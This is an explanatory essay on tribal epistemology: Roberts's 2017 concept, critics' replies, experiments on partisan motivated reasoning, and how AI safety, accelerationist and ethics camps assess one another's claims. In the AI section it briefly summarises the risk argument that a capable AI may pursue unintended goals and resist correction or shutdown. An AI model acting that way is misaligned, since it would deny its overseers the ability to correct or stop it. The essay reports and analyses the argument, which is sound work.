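# Tribal epistemology: judging information by whether it serves one's side

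## What David Roberts meant by tribal epistemology, and the first replies

Tribal epistemology is the practice of accepting or rejecting information according to whether it serves one's group and whether the group's leaders vouch for it. Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, including what counts as evidence and what justifies a belief. The American journalist David Roberts joined the two words in 2017 to describe what he thought had happened to conservative politics in the United States. By "tribe" he means a political or cultural group that people identify with and defend, not an ethnic or indigenous society.

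Roberts mostly covers energy and climate policy. In *The cure for misinformation is not more information or smarter news consumers*, a podcast episode from December 2025, he traces the idea to 2010, when he began writing about "post-truth politics". The essay that named it, "Donald Trump and the rise of tribal epistemology", appeared on the news site Vox on 22 March 2017. Some copies are dated 19 May, but the essay's Vox link includes the March date, and the blogger who wrote *Readings on tribes and tribalism* (2017) had posted about the essay by 23 March.

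Roberts (2017) contrasts judging a claim by common standards of evidence and a common understanding of the world with judging it by whether it "supports the tribe's values and goals and is vouchsafed by tribal leaders". When the second habit takes over, he writes, "good for our side" and "true" start to mean the same thing.

That definition has two parts. The first is whether it would help our side if people believed the information, and the second is whether someone who leads our side has endorsed it. A flattering rumour that no leader has repeated meets only the first condition, and an embarrassing admission by the party's own leader meets only the second. *Readings on tribes and tribalism*, a mostly admiring post, regrets that Roberts never elaborates the concept much further. The omission matters because taking an authority's word for something is not peculiar to tribes, as patients do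 it with doctors. Most of the accusation therefore rests on the first part, and on the claim that common standards no longer play any role in how people judge information.

### From the two universes to the White House

The essay opens with the conservative talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh telling his listeners that "we live in two universes". He said that the one run by the left was entirely a lie, and that he and his listeners lived in the other, where reality reigned. He placed government, academia, science and the media in the false universe and called them the "Four Corners of Deceit".

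Roberts treats this as a worldview with consequences, not as ranting. He reasons that if all four corners are corrupt, their claim to "transpartisan authority", meaning authority that binds every party, is a fraud. Without such authority, politics is a zero-sum contest between left and right, in which a sensible person trusts only their own side. This reasoning is better than it looks, because anyone who really believed these institutions were corrupt would be right to ignore them. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether Limbaugh's premise is false, and how false.

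Roberts gave his fullest answer to that in a follow-up that November, *America is facing an epistemic crisis* (2017). It discusses what may be called shared referees, institutions such as science, courts and the press whose findings opposing sides are expected to accept. Roberts argues that mainstream scientists and journalists answer to standards that transcend party, and have developed professional rules to help them separate truth from factional interest. They often fall short of those standards but still hold them as an ideal. Conservatives said that these referees had come to side with the left. On Roberts's account, they responded by building institutions that serve the right, rather than fairer referees. Conservative media, think tanks, lobbyists and politicians are separate on paper but in practice belong to one movement, "of and for the right". Gatekeepers had kept the conspiratorial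 fringe more or less in check through the early post-war decades, but the growth of right-wing media in the 1990s and 2000s ended their control.

An audience for all this was forming at the same time, as Americans sorted themselves into like-minded communities by race, class and ideology. Roberts holds that the Republican base became especially uniform, as it was mostly white, Christian and non-urban. The movement wanted lawmakers who worked from its own information and, in words that *Readings on tribes and tribalism* quotes, "a base that only trusts tribal news from tribal sources". This arrangement protects itself, because people who believe only their own outlets cannot learn from anyone else that those outlets have made a mistake.

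The last step in Roberts's argument is Trump's election, by which tribal epistemology had "found its way to the White House". The government, one of Limbaugh's four corners, was now run by people who shared his view of the other three. Trump spoke of a "running war" with the press, and his strategist Steve Bannon called the press "the opposition party".

### One side, and a press with two jobs

Roberts insists that the process is asymmetrical in two ways. He says both parties have moved apart since Reagan, but the right has moved much further. He also sees a difference in kind, because the left complains about particular calls while the right "sees the game itself, its institutions and norms, as the enemy". He argues that political reporters missed this because their professional habit is to describe two comparable teams.

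Roberts then argues that the press should keep refereeing policy disputes fairly and consistently, but should also defend the public square in which they take place, since journalism "cannot be neutral toward a threat to the conditions that make it possible". He concedes that these two jobs conflict, and that newspapers must not become, or look like, instruments of the Democrats. The conflict may be worse than he allows, because people who already think the press takes sides will see a newspaper that does the second job as proof. Roberts also has little faith in training audiences to be more discerning, and puts his hopes in the integrity of journalists and the strength of institutions.

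Roberts returned to the subject in an essay on 16 November 2019, during the first impeachment proceedings against Trump, who was accused of withholding military aid from Ukraine to force an investigation of Joe Biden's family. Roberts considered the facts so plain that the hearings would test whether conservative media could sustain an alternative account. The essay gives a shorter definition of tribal epistemology, "when tribalism comes to systematically subordinate epistemological principles", which Sheila Kennedy quoted on her blog. Roberts adds that people then judge what is true mainly by what is good for the tribe, and trust those who belong to it.

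The 2019 version leaves out the leaders. A claim no longer needs the endorsement of someone in charge, as it did in 2017, if the speaker is one of us. This makes the idea apply more widely, including to movements with no obvious leaders, but it also makes tribal epistemology harder to tell from the ordinary habit of believing one's friends. Only the word "systematically" distinguishes them. Roberts also says more about how the parallel institutions work. They copy the outward form of newspapers and universities, and fit the language of critical thinking around conclusions chosen in advance. They also exploit a shortcut used by many reporters and by voters who pay little attention, who take support from both parties as a sign that an idea is legitimate. A party can therefore make almost anything look merely partisan by withholding all support.

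### Who left whom

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published the best-known early reply. He agrees that the parties once shared gatekeepers, that Republicans left them, that the result is lopsided, and that the conservative outlets are worse than the ones they left, though he advises readers to discount that last judgement because he is a liberal. He disputes Roberts's claim that the right "has not sought greater fairness in mainstream institutions" but defected to create its own. In a passage quoted by Reason's *Some Conservative Spaces Are Tribal and Toxic*, he recalls conservatives spending some thirty years "alternately pleading, demanding, suing, legislating, and literally praying for greater fairness". He says they left only when that failed. He points to organisations such as Accuracy in Media and the Media Research Center, which existed to complain about bias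 in the mainstream press, and some of which were almost fifty years old.

Alexander also finds a weak citation in the essay itself. Roberts cites a Vox poll as showing that Trump's supporters lean authoritarian. As far as Alexander could tell, Vox had not released the poll, and political scientists with a sample of more than a thousand had found Trump's supporters less authoritarian than those of his rival Ted Cruz. One weak citation does not discredit a long essay, but Alexander argues that bias does more harm in a source that is supposed to be neutral than in a partisan one, where readers expect it.

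Alexander uses the example of Reddit, the large discussion site, to explain why the breakaway institutions turned out so badly even if their founders had a fair complaint. Reddit had banned some offensive users and topics a couple of years before, and objectors founded a copy called Voat, with much the same rules Reddit had before the change. A few ordinary users moved over out of curiosity or a belief in free speech, but so did nearly everyone Reddit had wanted to get rid of, so Voat became far nastier than the old Reddit.

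Suppose that a site has 10,000 members and 100 of them, or 1 per cent, are abusive. All 100 leave for the new site, and so do 99 of the other 9,900 members, which is also 1 per cent. The new site then has 199 members, and just over half of them are abusive, though nobody's character or opinions have changed. Alexander adds that the process reinforces itself. Each departure tilts the old institution further towards those who stay, which gives the next dissenter a stronger reason to leave. Meanwhile, those who stay see what the new place is like and conclude that they were right all along.

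This weakens Roberts's inference from what conservatives built to the conclusion that they never wanted neutral referees. If breakaway institutions attract extreme members whatever their founders intended, then how those institutions turned out is poor evidence of what the founders wanted. Alexander notes that Fox News launched with slogans like "Fair and Balanced". But a slogan is weak evidence, and he is not quite consistent, since he grants earlier in the same post that Fox lacks CNN's pretence of neutrality. Fox also differs from Voat in a way that favours Roberts. Voat's users sorted themselves, whereas Fox had owners, editors and a commercial strategy, and selection among viewers does not explain what those people chose to broadcast.

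Reason, a libertarian magazine, agreed with Alexander about the order of events and extended the charge to universities. It argues that some humanities departments have undergone the Fox News effect in reverse, pushed ever further left until their tribalism became as bad as anything on the right. Its main example is the campaign against Rebecca Tuvel, a philosopher whom critics accused of "enacting violence" over an article touching on transgender issues. It also cites a survey in which 18 per cent of social science professors called themselves Marxists. The Tuvel affair is a fair example of people judging a paper by whose side it helped. The survey is much weaker evidence, since it records what professors believe, not how they came to believe it.

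Reason also criticized Roberts himself. He lamented that conservatives had left the shared institutions, but when the *New York Times* hired Bret Stephens, a conservative columnist who did not support Trump, Roberts attacked the paper in Vox for taking on "a climate change bullshitter". The contrast is rhetorically effective, but it is less clear that it shows tribal epistemology. Roberts was complaining about accuracy on a subject he had covered for years, and institutions that act as referees are supposed to keep out bad claims. The charge would hold if he excused errors of the same size by a liberal columnist, but Reason offers no such case.

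Two of these objections contradict Roberts. If conservatives campaigned for decades to reform the mainstream institutions, his statement that they did not seek fairness is false. If university departments also judge work by its usefulness to their side, the habit is not confined to the right, although a handful of campus cases cannot show that it is equally common on the left. The rest of what Alexander and Reason say disputes the order of causes but not Roberts's description of the outcome. Both agree that the conservative media became more tribal than what they replaced, but they add that the mainstream institutions had already stopped being neutral. Roberts briefly concedes part of this in his essay, where he writes that the complaint of liberal bias was exaggerated but "not without foundation".

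The scholarly history is closer to the replies about the order of events, but closer to Roberts about the result. Kelkar (2019), in *Post-truth and the Search for Objectivity*, recounts how conservatives in the 1960s and 1970s noticed that liberals staffed most of academia and the press, perceived this "not unreasonably" as bias, and built their own think tanks and media. As a result, conservative media personalities gained a hold over Republican politicians that has no real counterpart among Democrats, who kept relying on newspapers and university research.

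Kelkar also gives a cause that neither side of the dispute dwells on. American newspapers in the early nineteenth century were openly partisan, and the ideal of objective reporting took hold only in the 1930s. It could work because both parties then included people on every side of the main questions, so a reporter could criticise anyone without seeming to favour one party. That mix depended on both parties accepting the disenfranchisement of Black Americans. Once the Democrats embraced civil rights in the 1960s, white Southerners began to leave the party, the parties sorted themselves by ideology, and reporters could no longer seem neutral in this way. On this account, the shared referees were the product of an unusual few decades and would have lost some of their authority whatever Limbaugh said.

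### Polarization or propaganda

In an essay for Boston Review, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen separates two kinds of story about American politics, a distinction that helps to place Roberts. In a polarization story, which Nguyen takes from the political philosopher Robert Talisse's book *Overdoing Democracy*, people cluster with those who agree with them, hear their opinions repeated, and grow more confident than their evidence warrants. This happens whatever their opinions are, so everyone is about equally at risk and equally to blame, and the remedy is contact across party lines. In a propaganda story, the blame usually falls on one side. Certain outlets and politicians spread falsehoods for power, and the remedy is to fight them.

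Nguyen's account of propaganda relies on *Network Propaganda*, by Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts (no connection with David Roberts's essay), who studied how people linked, tweeted and shared four million political stories over three years. They found no large difference in how often leading figures on each side made false statements. The fact-checkers at PolitiFact had rated 43 per cent of the statements they checked from the Republican Mitch McConnell as mostly false, and 41 per cent of those from the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, though the figure for Limbaugh was 81. Outlets from the centre to the far left formed one network whose members checked each other and usually retracted errors, while false stories in the network around Fox and Breitbart circulated without correction from anyone its audience trusted.

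Roberts mainly tells a propaganda story. He argues that identifiable people built the parallel institutions for a purpose, and his central claim is that the two sides are asymmetrical. But he also borrows from the polarization story the idea that Americans have sorted into like-minded communities. Liberals sort too, so he has to explain why sorting produced tribal epistemology among conservatives and a quarrelsome coalition among liberals. He points to the uniformity of the Republican base and the media it consumed. Alexander's account doesn't fit neatly into either of Nguyen's types. Its mechanism would work on any group that broke away from a larger one, so it is symmetrical in principle, but the result is lopsided because only one group left.

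Nguyen rejects the view, which many readers will share, that a symmetrical account is the safe place to begin and that Roberts, a liberal who finds the fault among conservatives, carries the burden of proof. He argues that "both sides do it" is a factual claim like any other, and that it comforts centrists as much as the propaganda story comforts the left. He finds the evidence for asymmetric propaganda stronger, because Talisse extrapolates from small laboratory groups to a whole country, but he says nothing is settled. This evidence may also help Roberts less than it seems to. Benkler and his colleagues measured the behaviour of outlets and the people who shared their stories, but tribal epistemology is supposed to happen when a person weighs a claim, and a map of links cannot show that directly. Whether individual liberals and conservatives bend evidence to the same degree is a separate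 question, which psychologists have tried to answer by experiment.

*Epistemic crisis* (2019), a short blog post on the impeachment essay, raised a different sort of objection. It argues that saying tribalism has overridden epistemology implies that some people know things without the influence of a social group, and that saying the right has had its biases "hacked" implies that everyone else resisted or had no biases. The post grants that bias and tribalism are real, but its practical worry is that once one side has classed the other as irrational, it has no reason left to argue with them.

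Roberts has since come to agree with most of this. In the 2025 episode, a conversation with the political scientist Samuel Bagg, he says that people hold nearly all their beliefs because someone they trusted told them, and that social identity largely decides whom they trust. He says the average person on the left accepts climate science for reasons just as arbitrary as those for which the average person on the right rejects it, since neither has gathered the evidence. The left has "epistemic luck", Bagg's term for having landed among people who trust reliable institutions. Roberts still thinks science and journalism deserve that trust, because they correct their errors over time and the alternatives do not. But on this view, relying on a group for one's beliefs no longer distinguishes tribal people from anyone else, and the case against the right has to rest on the quality of the institutions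 the right relies on.

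## How group loyalty could change what people believe, and how to test for it

If everyone takes most of their beliefs from people they trust, as Roberts now accepts, tribal epistemology has to mean something narrower than believing one's own side. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing one's mind in response to evidence, helps to pin it down:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

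The prior odds are how probable someone thinks a claim is before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are how probable they think it is afterwards. Odds of 4:1 in favour mean a probability of 80 per cent. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a new study concludes that a gun law has reduced murders. Before reading it, Ruth put the odds that the law worked at 4:1, and Omar put them at 1:4. Both think this result is three times as likely if the law works as if it doesn't, so they give it a likelihood ratio of 3. Ruth moves to 12:1, or about 92 per cent, and Omar to 3:4, or about 43 per cent. They still disagree, but both have moved towards believing that the law works. A second, independent study of the same quality that reached the same conclusion would take Omar to about 69 per cent.

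Clare also starts at 1:4. The result embarrasses her party, so she unconsciously finds reasons to call the study worthless. She gives it a likelihood ratio of 1 and stays at 20 per cent. Peter also starts and stays at 1:4, but because he sincerely believes that the researchers fiddle their data. He may be wrong about them, or even unfair, but he is applying a standard of evidence. Only Clare's reasoning is tribal epistemology, because she lets the study's effect on her side decide how much it counts.

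Psychologists call what Clare does motivated reasoning, which means unconsciously assessing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. The motive need not involve a group, as when a parent cannot believe that their child steals. In tribal epistemology, the motive concerns the group's interests or one's standing in it.

### Reversing the result

Clare and Peter hold the same belief and would say much the same things about the study. But if the same authors had used the same method and found that the law failed, Clare would welcome the study and Peter would still distrust it. Many experiments on partisan bias test for this difference by keeping the source and method fixed, reversing the conclusion, and seeing whether people's opinion of the work changes.

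In a well-known 2011 study, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues asked people whether various equally qualified scientists were experts worth listening to on climate change, nuclear waste or gun control. Participants tended to accept a scientist as an expert only if the scientist's view was the usual one in their own cultural group (recounted in van Doorn 2024, *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information*). Kahan's explanation is that people depend on their group for friendship and support. Being wrong about the climate does an individual almost no harm, but disagreeing with all their friends about it may do a good deal.

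People with no motive to favor their side might give the same answers as people who have one. Scott Alexander gives an example in *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020). If a friend in Berkeley tells him she saw a coyote near her house, he believes her, because coyotes live in the nearby hills. If she reports a polar bear, he assumes she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating. He is right to treat the same witness differently depending on whether her report fits what he already believed.

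The same reasoning applies to scientific studies. Suppose Ruth and Omar both think that half of all studies of gun laws are sound and always get the right answer, while the other half are so flawed that their results are no better than a coin toss. A study then has a 75 per cent chance of reporting success if the law works and a 25 per cent chance if it doesn't, which gives the likelihood ratio of 3 used above. Omar, who thinks the law has a 20 per cent chance of working, expects a sound study that reports success 10 per cent of the time and a flawed one that does so 25 per cent of the time. If the study reports success, he should put the chance that it is sound at 10 in 35, or 29 per cent. Ruth, who gives the law an 80 per cent chance, should put it at 40 in 65, or 62 per cent. If the study had reported failure, their ratings would be swapped. Neither of them cares which answer is true,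 and both give the result the same weight, but an experimenter who asked them to rate the study's quality would see what looks like partisan bias in both.

One way around this problem is to use news on which people have no prior leaning. An experimenter can ask someone for a crime figure that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low, then send a message saying that the true figure is higher or lower. Because the person considered both messages equally likely to be true, their prior beliefs give them no reason to trust the unwelcome one less. In an experiment of this kind by the economist Michael Thaler, participants still gave more trust to messages that favoured their party. This is better evidence of motivated reasoning than the expert study, though the news was rather artificial.

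### Trust or advocacy

Some philosophers think that most partisans are like Peter. Neil Levy argues that people judge a speaker by competence and by whether the speaker wishes them well, and that they often take shared politics as a sign of goodwill. McKenna explains in *Asymmetrical Irrationality* that a conservative who doubts climate scientists and a liberal who believes them can therefore be equally reasonable as individuals. Once a scientific question becomes political, a scientist who states the consensus may look to conservatives like an opponent, and people are usually right to be wary of what opponents tell them.

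Van Doorn extends this defence to competence. A voter who wants universal healthcare cannot check the details of a plan to fund prescription drugs, but an expert who shares that aim is more likely to recommend a plan the voter would consider good. He also argues that opponents have more reason to mislead on more polarized topics, so it makes more sense to discount what they say. If that is right, people have the most reason to distrust the other side on the subjects where outsiders are quickest to suspect tribalism.

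One problem with the trust account is that politicians exploit their own supporters as well as their opponents, so shared politics is a poor guarantee of goodwill. People also seem to take many of their opinions from their party. The political scientist Matthew Levendusky looked at cases where a person's position on an issue no longer matched their party's, and found that 53 per cent involved a change of position and only 28 per cent a change of party. Someone who adopts the party's values cannot cite those shared values as an independent reason to trust it. In another experiment, people preferred to defer to political allies even about how to classify made-up shapes. Van Doorn suggests that they may have expected allies to be less likely to deceive them. That is possible, but it extends the idea of a sensible cue to a task that has little to do with politics.

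The way opinions cluster is also some evidence that group loyalty shapes belief. Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, discusses a survey of 406 people on nine political questions with little logical connection, such as gun control, the minimum wage and affirmative action. A single left–right factor accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in the answers. Joshi argues that partisans who think their own side is right about all such questions must also think the other side is reliably wrong about them, and it is hard to see what would make anyone so consistently wrong about unrelated things. This is a good reason for partisans to be less confident, but it doesn't distinguish Clare from Peter, because people who sincerely trust the same few sources will also end up with matching opinions.

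The philosopher Daniel Williams accepts that most of the standard experiments fit either explanation, but he thinks motivated reasoning explains the whole pattern better. He suggests that people who identify with a party want it to win, so they unconsciously act as its press secretaries. They look for whatever would justify its claim to power, and come to believe it themselves. Because a press secretary has to stay plausible, Williams expects partisans to concede clear facts but interpret them in the party's favour.

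He cites several findings that this explains better than trust does. During the Iraq war, Democrats and Republicans in one sample came to agree on the number of American casualties and on the failure to find weapons of mass destruction, but disagreed about whether the casualties were high or low and why nobody had found the weapons. When the economy is plainly bad, partisans agree that it is and argue over whom to blame. They also exaggerate dangers that their party promises to deal with, which is natural for an advocate but odd if people simply believe what is comfortable. People's belief in climate change also shifts depending on whether the facts are presented with policies their party likes.

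The most telling evidence comes from outside party politics. Experimenters randomly assigned people to argue for one side of a question they had no stake in, and found that their beliefs soon moved towards that side. Because of the random assignment, the two groups did not start with different priors or trust different sources, so the role itself must have changed their minds. This shows that advocacy can bias belief, but not how much of ordinary partisanship works that way. Williams's theory is also flexible enough that it can count both refusing to concede a fact and conceding it as support. The theory's prediction that partisans who concede a fact will promptly reinterpret it is easier to prove wrong, and the Iraq study supports it.

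Williams also argues, less convincingly, that partisan media are so obviously slanted that anyone who wanted the truth would avoid them. The slant is obvious to people who distrust those outlets, but Levy argues that the audience has reasons to trust them. Williams accepts that people care about both accuracy and their side, so the open question is how much each matters, and to whom.

### Whether both sides are equally biased

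*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled the results of 51 experiments with 18,815 American participants. Each experiment gave liberals and conservatives information that was virtually identical except for which side it favoured. Participants judged the information itself, for instance by rating a study's methods, rather than only giving their opinion on the wider issue. The team measured bias as a correlation, with 0 meaning that people rated welcome and unwelcome information alike.

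The average bias was 0.245, a small to medium effect. It was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, and when the team compared the two groups within each experiment, the average difference was 0.009, indistinguishable from zero. Kahan's expert study showed more bias than most, at 0.307 for liberals and 0.370 for conservatives. Results varied widely, and by the team's estimates, either side might well be somewhat more biased in any particular experiment. Published studies showed about twice as much bias as unpublished ones (0.266 against 0.139), so the overall average may be a little high.

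About half of the experiments changed what the information implied, and the rest changed who endorsed it, for example by attributing the same welfare policy to Democrats or to Republicans. The two types correspond roughly to the two parts of Roberts's definition, whether a claim helps the side and whether its leaders vouch for it. The average bias was almost the same in both. But the endorsement experiments are weaker evidence about motive because, as Ditto and colleagues acknowledge, following a party one usually agrees with can be a sensible shortcut.

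*Tribalism is Human Nature* (Clark, Liu and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for the symmetry. It argues that humans evolved amid conflict between groups, in which loyal groups tended to win and groups rewarded their loyal members. Holding a belief firmly signals loyalty, and sincere believers also argue better for the group than cynics do. Because liberals and conservatives share this ancestry, the researchers start by assuming that both are equally biased, and they read the meta-analysis as support. That support is not independent, because three of the paper's four authors had also worked on the meta-analysis. Shared ancestry also makes it likely that everyone is capable of tribal bias, but it is weak evidence of how strongly a particular movement rewards or discourages it.

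Clark and colleagues expect bias to be strongest where a question matters morally to the group and the truth is unclear. They do not claim that the two sides are equally biased on every question. In their view, conservatives are more motivated than liberals to reject human-caused climate change, while liberals are more biased than conservatives on questions about disadvantaged groups, such as women and Black Americans.

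The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost object that the overall balance may come from the choice of studies. Their paper *False Equivalence* (2019) points out that most of the experiments were designed for other purposes, and argues that the choices of topic and method systematically avoided producing differences between left and right. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and his co-authors reply that the experiments covered many of the most contentious issues in American politics, though they have no evidence that the experiments were representative. They add that a mostly liberal profession might equally have chosen topics that hid liberal bias. Neither side can show which way the selection skewed the results. Ditto and his co-authors also doubt that anyone could define a representative sample, which limits their own result. If bias depends on the topic, as Clark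 and colleagues say, the near-equality reflects the topics researchers happened to choose, and a different mix might have shown more bias on either side.

Baron and Jost also say that the experiments don't measure irrational bias, because people may reasonably judge new information by what they already believe. Ditto answers that people's prior beliefs should affect their conclusions but not their rating of the evidence. The example of Ruth and Omar shows that this is too strong when readers can't tell whether a study is sound. But he is right that someone who judged evidence only by its fit with their opinions could never learn anything. He is more persuasive about cases that leave less room for doubt. People who watched the same video of a protest were more likely to see intimidation when they opposed the protesters' cause, and people judged the same dirty campaign trick more wrong when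 the other party used it. His remaining example, that people accept a doubtful ballot mark if the vote is for their own candidate, is weak because that experiment had 100 participants and a correlation of 0.041 in the meta-analysis, which is no clear sign of bias.

Roberts's claim of asymmetry mainly concerned institutions, so it could hold even if individuals on both sides are equally biased. Suppose two groups each believe 90 per cent of what their own side's outlets report, but one side's outlets are right 95 per cent of the time and the other's 70 per cent. The second group will hold far more false beliefs, though an experimenter who gave both groups the same studies would find no difference between them. Ditto accepts this possibility, and says that the accuracy of people's beliefs reveals little about how they reason. His experiments could not have detected a gap in accuracy like this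 one, because they deliberately gave both sides matching information.

Levy, like Samuel Bagg, thinks liberals have been luckier in the experts they defer to. Whether the less lucky group is irrational depends partly on how irrationality is defined. As McKenna notes, some philosophers judge a belief only by what the believer is in a position to recognise, and both groups may pass that test. Others require that beliefs be formed in a way that generally leads to the truth, and people who trust unreliable outlets will fail that test however careful they are.

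### Loyalty to the truth

All of this treats loyalty as something that interferes with the search for truth, but the political theorist Matt Sleat thinks this contrast is wrong. In *Truth and Loyalty*, Sleat (2023) quotes Roberts's definition as a typical statement of the contrast and replies that a commitment to truthfulness is also part of an identity. People who trust scientists, check their facts and despise wishful thinking usually learned to value these things among others who did too. Loyalty to that way of life can help them accept an unwelcome result.

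His example is the telegram that the American diplomat George Kennan sent from Moscow in 1946. Kennan wrote that the Soviet government picked facts to support what it already thought, whereas "with us" facts tested and reshaped an outlook. Kennan was praising truthfulness, but he was also appealing to his readers' loyalty by telling them what sort of people Americans were.

Sleat considers some identities better than others for finding the truth. He distinguishes those whose members would revise any part that conflicted with the truth from those that protect at least one part from revision. Conspiracy theorists care about truth, sometimes fanatically, but they tend to choose methods and authorities that suit political beliefs they already hold. On this view, Clare's loyalty to her party is a fault only because it keeps her from accepting any evidence against the party's reputation.

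The distinction is hard to apply because almost every group says it follows the evidence. Sleat adds that people who pride themselves on truthfulness have a motive to believe they live up to it, and says they tend to belong to "the only tribe that does not think of itself as a tribe". What a group says about itself is therefore poor evidence. A better test is whether members changed their minds when a result went against something the group cared about, and whether the first to do so kept their standing.

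## How the AI camps judge one another's claims

Disputes about artificial intelligence (AI) are full of accusations like the one Roberts made against conservatives. People who fear an AI catastrophe, people who want AI built faster and people who study the harm it already does suspect one another of believing whatever suits their side.

People in the AI safety camp worry mainly about loss of control or catastrophe from advanced AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual reasoning. Nobody can specify exactly what they want from a very capable system, so it may end up pursuing something else. Whatever its goal, it will probably achieve more if it keeps running and gains resources, which gives it a reason to resist anyone who tries to correct it or switch it off. Some people in this camp worry more about someone using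 AI to make a biological weapon.

Accelerationists hold that companies should develop AI faster and that restraint does more harm than good. The investor Marc Andreessen titled a 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, and anyone who expects that much from a technology will consider delay a serious harm.

The AI ethics camp focuses mainly on harms AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance and the concentration of power. Its members trace these harms to prejudice and inequality, which the technology copies and amplifies, and they hold the companies that build it responsible.

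### Where the labels fail

Opponents call people in the safety camp "doomers", but many of those people campaign for rules because they think humanity can avoid catastrophe, so the word fits badly. The politer names, "safety" and "ethics", can also mislead. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, point out that reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that biased police software is no danger to the people it misidentifies. Using "ethics" as the other camp's name wrongly suggests that protecting future generations is not an ethical matter.

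Many people also belong to two camps or to none. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warns of catastrophe while building some of the most powerful models. Followers of "d/acc", or defensive accelerationism, want to speed up the technologies that protect people and are warier of the rest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk. One expert, who takes catastrophe seriously for the ethics camp's reasons, named the idea that the risk comes from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

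Any two of the three camps can agree on something against the third. The safety and ethics camps both think that AI is dangerous enough to need binding rules and that accelerationists play down the dangers. The ethics camp and the accelerationists agree that extinction should not be a main concern at present. Accelerationists and the safety camp agree that AI is improving very fast, a claim many in the ethics camp have regarded as hype. People can also share a position for different reasons. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued together that AI was not a threat to humanity's existence. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought engineers would solve the problems as they arose, while Mitchell doubted that AI would be capable enough to pose such a threat any time soon.

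### Who works with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) offers the best evidence that safety and ethics researchers form separate groups. The study, which first appeared in December 2025, covers 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg and Miller sorted the papers into safety and ethics and mapped who had written with whom. About 83 per cent of collaborations were within one field, and about 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two.

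The second figure is less striking than it sounds, because a few prolific people hold most scientific networks together. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the best-connected 5 per cent of authors still lay on 86.4 per cent of the shortest paths between the two groups, compared with 88.1 per cent in the real network. The distance between researchers is a better sign of separation. Five steps from co-author to co-author were enough to connect 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, moderately lower than the 21.5 per cent expected with random labels.

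None of this shows biased judgement, because groups of researchers can be separate for other reasons. Cardiologists seldom write papers with dermatologists, for example, because they have different skills and go to different conferences. A better test would be to reverse an ethics paper's conclusion and see whether safety researchers then rated its methods differently. Separation may still help a bias persist, since people who never work together have fewer chances to correct each other.

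Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, come a little closer to measuring judgement by examining how researchers in each field write about the other. They had a language model classify 3,555 papers and checked 272 of them by hand. They found that 95.4 per cent of the papers barely engaged with the other field. Only 32 were what they call radical confrontation, meaning an effort to discredit the other side, and 26 of those came from ethics. Even these need not be tribal. One of their examples is an argument about evidence, that fears about loss of control presume abilities that deployed AI systems often lack. The study left out social media and forums such as LessWrong, where people may well be ruder about the other field.

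Bristow and colleagues go further and argue that the division is partly a caricature. It became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed it, and other researchers objected that it neglected harms the industry was already causing. One group was then caricatured as caring only about bias and the other only about extinction, but Bristow and colleagues point out that both distrust the companies, worry about competitive pressure and support many of the same policies. They accept that the two groups sincerely disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control.

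This is compatible with the network study, since people can want the same law without ever writing a paper together. Bristow and colleagues' claim that only a minority reject efforts to bring the groups together is weaker, because they give no count. Even an inaccurate caricature can do harm, because someone who believes that the other group cares only about extinction has a reason to discount whatever it says about anything else.

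### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The ethics camp's most familiar charge is that warnings about extinction distract from the damage AI is doing now. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made this charge under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Swoboda and colleagues break the charge into several causal claims: that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, and turns the attention of companies and lawmakers towards the future, so present harms go unaddressed. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. They add that extra money could also pay for work on present harms. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check the argument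 but doesn't weaken the point about ChatGPT.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, though half of the 3,000 people in the second experiment were British. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated outcomes on measures such as how likely each was and how much it would matter.

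The catastrophic headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but people still thought present harms were more likely. Only the second experiment hinted that the headlines distracted people from present harms. Those who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third and largest experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The published figures imply that the true effect in that experiment was between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the second experiment's looks unlikely.

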